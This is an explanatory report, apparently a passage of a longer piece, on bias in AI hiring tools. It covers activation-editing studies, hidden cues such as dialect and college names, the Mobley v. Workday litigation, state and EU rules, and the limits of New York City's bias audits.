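The study steered a model towards AAE so that it could continue a text in the writer's own dialect. Employers have a slightly different goal, since they want two answers with the same content to get the same score. Moving activations to a midpoint between the dialects might suit that goal better, but the researchers didn't try it, and they didn't test hiring.

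### Cues nobody listed

An edit for race or gender can also reduce bias from cues nobody used to build it. Karvonen and Marks found their race direction using scenarios about Black and white people, without a list of colleges. Their edit still reduced the college gap in Mistral from 7.6 points in favour of Howard and Morehouse to 1.0 point in favour of Georgetown and Emory. This suggests that the model was inferring race from the college and that the edit blocked the inference. In Gemma 3 12B, the edit overcorrected slightly, leaving an average gap of 2.2 points in favour of Georgetown and Emory.

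The edit is unlikely to remove an effect that doesn't depend on race or gender. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for such effects automatically. A language model read 30 applications and suggested features that might influence decisions. The researchers then strengthened or removed each feature in hundreds or thousands of applications and checked whether it changed the decision without being cited as a factor in the written reasoning.

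In hiring, models showed unstated preferences for women and for Black candidates, mostly of 3 to 5 points. One model, QwQ-32B, also accepted candidates who spoke Spanish 4 points more often, although the job didn't require Spanish. In loan decisions, two models favoured formal writing and three favoured signs of good English. A direction that separates Black from white applicants might not affect any of these preferences.

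Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was positive about Black people when the prompt named race but negative about people who wrote in African American English (AAE). If a hiring model has the same pattern, editing it to remove the effect of race could remove the preference for Black applicants but leave the penalty for AAE, making some Black applicants worse off. None of the studies described here tested this.

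The automatic search can help find missing cues, but it covers only features that a language model suggests. It also excludes features that the reasoning cites. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, so the omission that Karvonen and Marks found in written reasoning isn't universal.

### The argument over blinding

Redaction and activation editing both aim to blind a model to group membership. Christian and Mazor acknowledge that knowing certain facts can sometimes make a decision fairer. Suppose a two-year career break lowers a man's chance of doing a job well from 60% to 40%, but leaves a woman's at 60%, because women more often take breaks to raise children. Among the applicants with a break, 300 are women and 100 are men. A blind model gives all 400 the average chance, 55%, and ranks them below everyone without a break.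 The 300 women are just as capable as the people ranked above them.

A model that used gender would rank these women correctly, but it would also rank a man below a woman with an identical record. Gao and colleagues argue that a tool that systematically favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. By that standard, the tool should not use gender, even if its results are unequal.

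Part of this disagreement has a practical solution. Blinding hides unequal impact only if the employer stops recording group membership. The employer can instead keep that information out of the model and use it separately to compare selection rates. If the comparison shows that career breaks count unfairly against women, the employer can stop penalising breaks for both men and women, although this gives up some accurate information about the men.

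It is harder to decide whether a tool should favour a group to make up for discrimination elsewhere. When the prompt included Meta's text, Mistral accepted about 45% of Black candidates and 34% of white candidates before the edit, and about 33% of each afterwards. The gap closed almost entirely because the model accepted fewer Black candidates. People who believe in strict equal treatment would call that a success, but those who saw the preference as compensation for biased recruiters would call it a loss.

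### What an employer can do with a closed model

An employer that uses a commercial model through its vendor's interface can redact applications, write instructions, and score redacted text in a separate request. It can fine-tune the model only if the vendor offers that service. It can't change the corpus or edit activations, although the vendor could. To edit activations itself, the employer would need an open model, such as Mistral Small.

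Redaction is the most dependable of these options for names and pronouns. An instruction is easy to add but unreliable alone. Whichever option it chooses, the employer should test the exact prompt it plans to use, including the company description and selection rule, by swapping names, colleges and dialect in otherwise identical applications.

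## What discrimination law and required audits can detect

US federal law doesn't require employers to test a screening tool before they use it. Applicants who suspect discrimination have to complain or sue afterwards. If a tool rejects someone over a hidden cue, such as a turn of phrase or the name of a college, they have little evidence of it, because they get the same rejection email as everyone else.

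### Why hidden cues lead to unequal-impact claims

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race and sex, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act covers people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act covers disability. Under all three laws, an applicant can allege intentional discrimination or unequal impact.

Intent is hard to show when the bias comes from a model. The applicant needs evidence that someone meant to disadvantage their group, not just that someone knew a policy would do so. If a tool learned to penalize African American English (AAE) from its training corpus, nobody chose the penalty, and the vendor may not know about it. Dialect also isn't a protected trait, and the tool formally treats everyone who writes "he be driving" alike, whatever their race.

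An unequal-impact claim doesn't depend on anyone's motive. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) says the applicant must show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity between groups. Under Title VII, the employer can defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. It could probably defend a test of written standard English for an editor, but not for a warehouse worker.

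The difficulty lies in proving the disparity. Applicants see only their own rejections, and they need figures for whole groups.

### Mobley v. Workday

That court is hearing *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known case about AI screening. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected each time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He also alleges that Workday's tools rely on biased training data.

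Judge Rita Lin decided in July 2024 which claims could continue. At that stage, a judge must assume the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so her order contains no finding about what the software does.

Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that these laws didn't cover it because it was a software vendor. The laws also apply to an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday by having it decide whom to reject and whom to advance. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40. The company that made the spreadsheet isn't the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

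She also considered a vendor that deliberately builds a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges and doesn't tell the employers who use it. The employers don't intend to discriminate, so unless the law covers the vendor, apparently nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. The agent theory would make the vendor liable, but only if it acted on purpose. If the model learned to penalize those graduates by accident, the discrimination would still be unintentional.

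Mobley's applications contained cues of this kind, including a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college. Judge Lin accepted that Workday's tools could plausibly infer his race and age from such details. She still dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had given no facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate. She let his unequal-impact claims proceed based on the number and timing of his rejections, the alleged bias in the training data, the research cited in his complaint, and the complaint's account of Amazon's abandoned tool.

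A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than they may seem. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the applicants cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that same independent chance, about 4 in 10,000 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. If the jobs were more competitive and the chance was 4%, about 1 in 60 would be. Among millions of applicants, many would have a record like Mobley's without any discrimination.

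### From one applicant to thousands

In May 2025, Judge Lin allowed other people to join the age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them, and the result must have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. The order excludes people whom an employer screened only by its own criteria.

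Members don't have to show that they would have got the job, because the alleged harm is having to compete on unequal terms. Their qualifications may still matter if they seek compensation. The standard for certification at this stage is low. Certification lets the applicants notify others about the case, and Workday can challenge it once both sides have gathered evidence.

The ruling of 22 June 2026 is the most relevant to hidden cues. One of the applicants, Jill Hughes, alleges that Workday's tools can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave or a pattern of treatment and recovery, and screen people out because of them. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that her claim concerns asthma and surviving cancer. Judge Lin let the claim proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she was deciding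 whether these new allegations fell within the changes she had permitted, not whether the tools do any of this.

The judge also allowed claims under California's discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Applicants in other states may therefore be able to use that law. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the applicants hadn't asked permission to add it.

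*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) describes two other rulings that limit what the applicants can find out. In May 2026, the court held that Workday could keep its bias tests of one tool, Candidate Skills Match, confidential because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, and confirmed this in July. The applicants would have to seek that data from hundreds of separate employers.

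The applicants asked in September 2026 to bring claims about race, sex, age and disability as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments:

- For most of those 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI scored them at all.
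- Recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject.
- The applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't.
- The applicants' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contain no ages.

Employers everywhere reject most applications, so similar stories of rejection from both sets of employers don't rule out a difference in how often they reject older applicants. The comparison would be strong evidence if it showed that those rates were the same.

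The missing ages are a more serious problem for the applicants. Judge Lin had earlier suggested using graduation years as a substitute. The applicants may therefore need to detect age bias with the same proxy that could have caused it. Someone alleging dialect bias would have no comparable field to use.

Workday denies the claims and says that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Even if that is accurate, the technology could still be biased through proxies. For example, a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, is a job qualification that also indicates an applicant's likely race and sex.

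### Kistler v. Eightfold

Another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, was filed in California in January 2026 under consumer reporting law, so the plaintiffs do not need to prove bias. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), the suit alleges that Eightfold, the company behind Match Score, creates profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure.

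If applicants gained a right to see these profiles, they could spot a false or irrelevant inference about themselves. They still wouldn't know how the tool scored anyone else, so they couldn't tell whether it treated their group worse.

### The federal retreat

The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024 with its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae*. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* describes the order as telling the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using unequal impact in their enforcement work. Mills describes it more mildly, as telling agencies to give such cases lower priority. The order sets elimination as the policy and instructs agencies to give these cases lower priority. The Bloomberg article also reports that the EEOC guidance on AI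 cited in support of Mobley has since been deleted.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote unequal-impact claims into Title VII in 1991. Private applicants can still sue, and Judge Lin certified the age group in the Workday case about three weeks after Trump signed the order. In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, the law firm Fisher Phillips expected few or no new federal cases of this kind, but more state claims and private class actions.

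Private lawsuits are a poor substitute for EEOC investigations when the cue a hiring tool uses is hidden. The EEOC can demand an employer's records during an investigation, before anyone has sued. Applicants who sue usually have to persuade a judge that discrimination is plausible before they can see any data.

### State and European rules

Mills describes several states as filling the gap that the federal government left, but Illinois and Colorado passed their laws in 2024, before the executive order.

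| Place | Status | Relevance to hidden cues |
|---|---|---|
| California | Regulations in force since 1 October 2025 | Define a proxy as a trait closely correlated with a protected one, and require employers to keep records for four years |
| Illinois | In force since 1 January 2026 | Bans AI use with a discriminatory effect, and the use of postcodes as a proxy |
| Connecticut | In force since 1 October 2026, with fuller notice duties from 1 October 2027 | Employers can't use the AI's role as a defence |
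| Colorado | A law signed on 14 May 2026 replaced the 2024 act | The 2024 act required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination |
| European Union | Duties for recruitment tools originally due on 2 August 2026; in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest | Developers must examine their data for possible biases |

Illinois also requires employers to notify people about their use of AI (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Applicants learn from the notice that a tool assessed them, but not what influenced its assessment. The Illinois ban on postcodes covers one proxy and is easy to apply, while California's definition of a proxy could cover a college, a club or possibly a dialect. Under either law, someone still has to discover and prove the discriminatory effect.

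Connecticut's law stops an employer from blaming the software, but the applicant must first establish discrimination. Mills explains that the state's human rights commission may consider whether the employer tested for bias, but doesn't have to accept testing as a defence. That gives employers some reason to look for hidden cues.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to look for these cues. It classes recruitment software as high-risk, and its duty to examine data covers more than race and sex. It also lets developers process sensitive personal data under strict conditions when they need it to detect and correct bias. But the Act doesn't prescribe tests for particular cues, and most developers of recruitment tools will assess their own compliance.

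### What New York City's audits calculate

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. They must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's adverse impact ratio from the selection rates. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics* explains that the ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations such as Black women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although the figure might help an applicant sue.

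*Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits measure only unequal impact by race and gender. A tool that rejected every applicant over 60, or everyone who mentioned a disability, could pass with perfect ratios.

A penalty for dialect can also disappear inside a racial average. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants are equally qualified. The tool slightly favours Black names, as several models have done in name-swap audits, but marks down answers with features of AAE, which 100 of the Black applicants use:

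| | Applicants | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Black applicants, no AAE features | 900 | 486 | 54% |
| Black applicants, AAE features | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All Black applicants | 1,000 | 506 | 50.6% |

The audit would report a ratio of 0.99, with white applicants slightly behind. The published figures would not show that the 100 applicants who used AAE passed at 0.4 times the white rate.

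A strict cut-off can also turn a slight bias into a large gap, which using the median can hide. An employer that interviews only the top few per cent may therefore treat groups much less equally than its published ratio suggests.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, from a vendor's blog, gives details from the December 2025 audit. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, which routed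 only 3 correctly.

The department had received two complaints in two years. Better call handling might bring in more, but few about hidden cues, because applicants can't complain about a penalty they don't know exists. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including doing more reviews without waiting for complaints. These reviews check whether employers follow the audit law, so even perfect enforcement wouldn't fix gaps in what the audits cover.

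Few employers seem to publish audits. In a study described in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, students looked at the websites of 267 employers with open jobs covered by the law and found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. Employers that don't use a covered tool have nothing to publish, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. But outsiders can't tell these employers from those that ignore the law. Most of the published audits showed ratios above the four-fifths threshold, which isn't very reassuring, since employers with poor results have the most reason not to publish.

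### Two ways to audit a tool

New York's method uses real applicants' results when they are available. The main alternative is to submit matched applications that differ in one cue, as in the name-swap audits.

| | Selection rates of real applicants | Matched applications |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor needs | Each applicant's group and result | Access to the tool and a list of cues to try |
| What it can show | How many people in each group passed in actual use | Whether a particular cue changed the result |
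| What it can't show | Why the rates differ | How many real applicants the cue affects |
| Dialect | Invisible unless someone records it | Can be tested by rewriting the same answers |

In the invented example, an auditor could take the answers of the 100 applicants who used AAE, rewrite them in Standard American English without changing the content, and run both versions through the tool. If 54% of the rewritten answers passed, compared with 20% of the originals, the dialect penalty would be obvious.

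Matched applications can also miss discrimination. The trucking company's physical test allegedly screened out women, but a man and a woman with the same result would get the same outcome, so a matched comparison would find nothing wrong. Comparing selection rates would reveal the gap, and someone would then have to ask whether the job needs that much strength.

An applicant suing over dialect discrimination would benefit from both methods. They could use matched applications to show that the tool penalises AAE, and selection rates to show how many more Black applicants fail because of it. They would also need the settings the employer used, since a different prompt or cut-off can change the result.

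### The case for and against mandatory audits

The strongest reason to require audits is that little evidence would otherwise become public. Workday says it tests its products rigorously, but the court has allowed it to withhold at least some of the results. A legal duty to publish audit results would let applicants, regulators and employers choosing between tools examine them. Audits can also detect discrimination against people who never suspect it and would never sue.

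Critics can point to New York, where the rule has led to few reports and enforcement has been weak. A narrow audit may do harm if employers treat a good ratio as proof of fairness. Vendors have a reason to improve the numbers the law makes them publish. They could do this by raising scores for some members of a group while others remain at a disadvantage, as in the dialect example.

Required audits may also discourage employers from using AI hiring tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers avoided the tools because of Local Law 144, even though the city wasn't enforcing it. Whether this helped applicants depends on whether the tools were more biased than the recruiters who replaced them, and the law doesn't require audits of recruiters' decisions.

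These objections apply mostly to the kind of audit New York chose. A law could require selection rates at the employer's real cut-off, broken down by job, and matched tests for dialect, disability and age. This would cost more, and small employers would have to rely on their vendors for most of the audit. Regulators would also have to decide which cues to test. If they published the full list, vendors could tune their tools to pass those tests without correcting bias linked to other cues, so it would be sensible to keep part of the list secret and change it every year.
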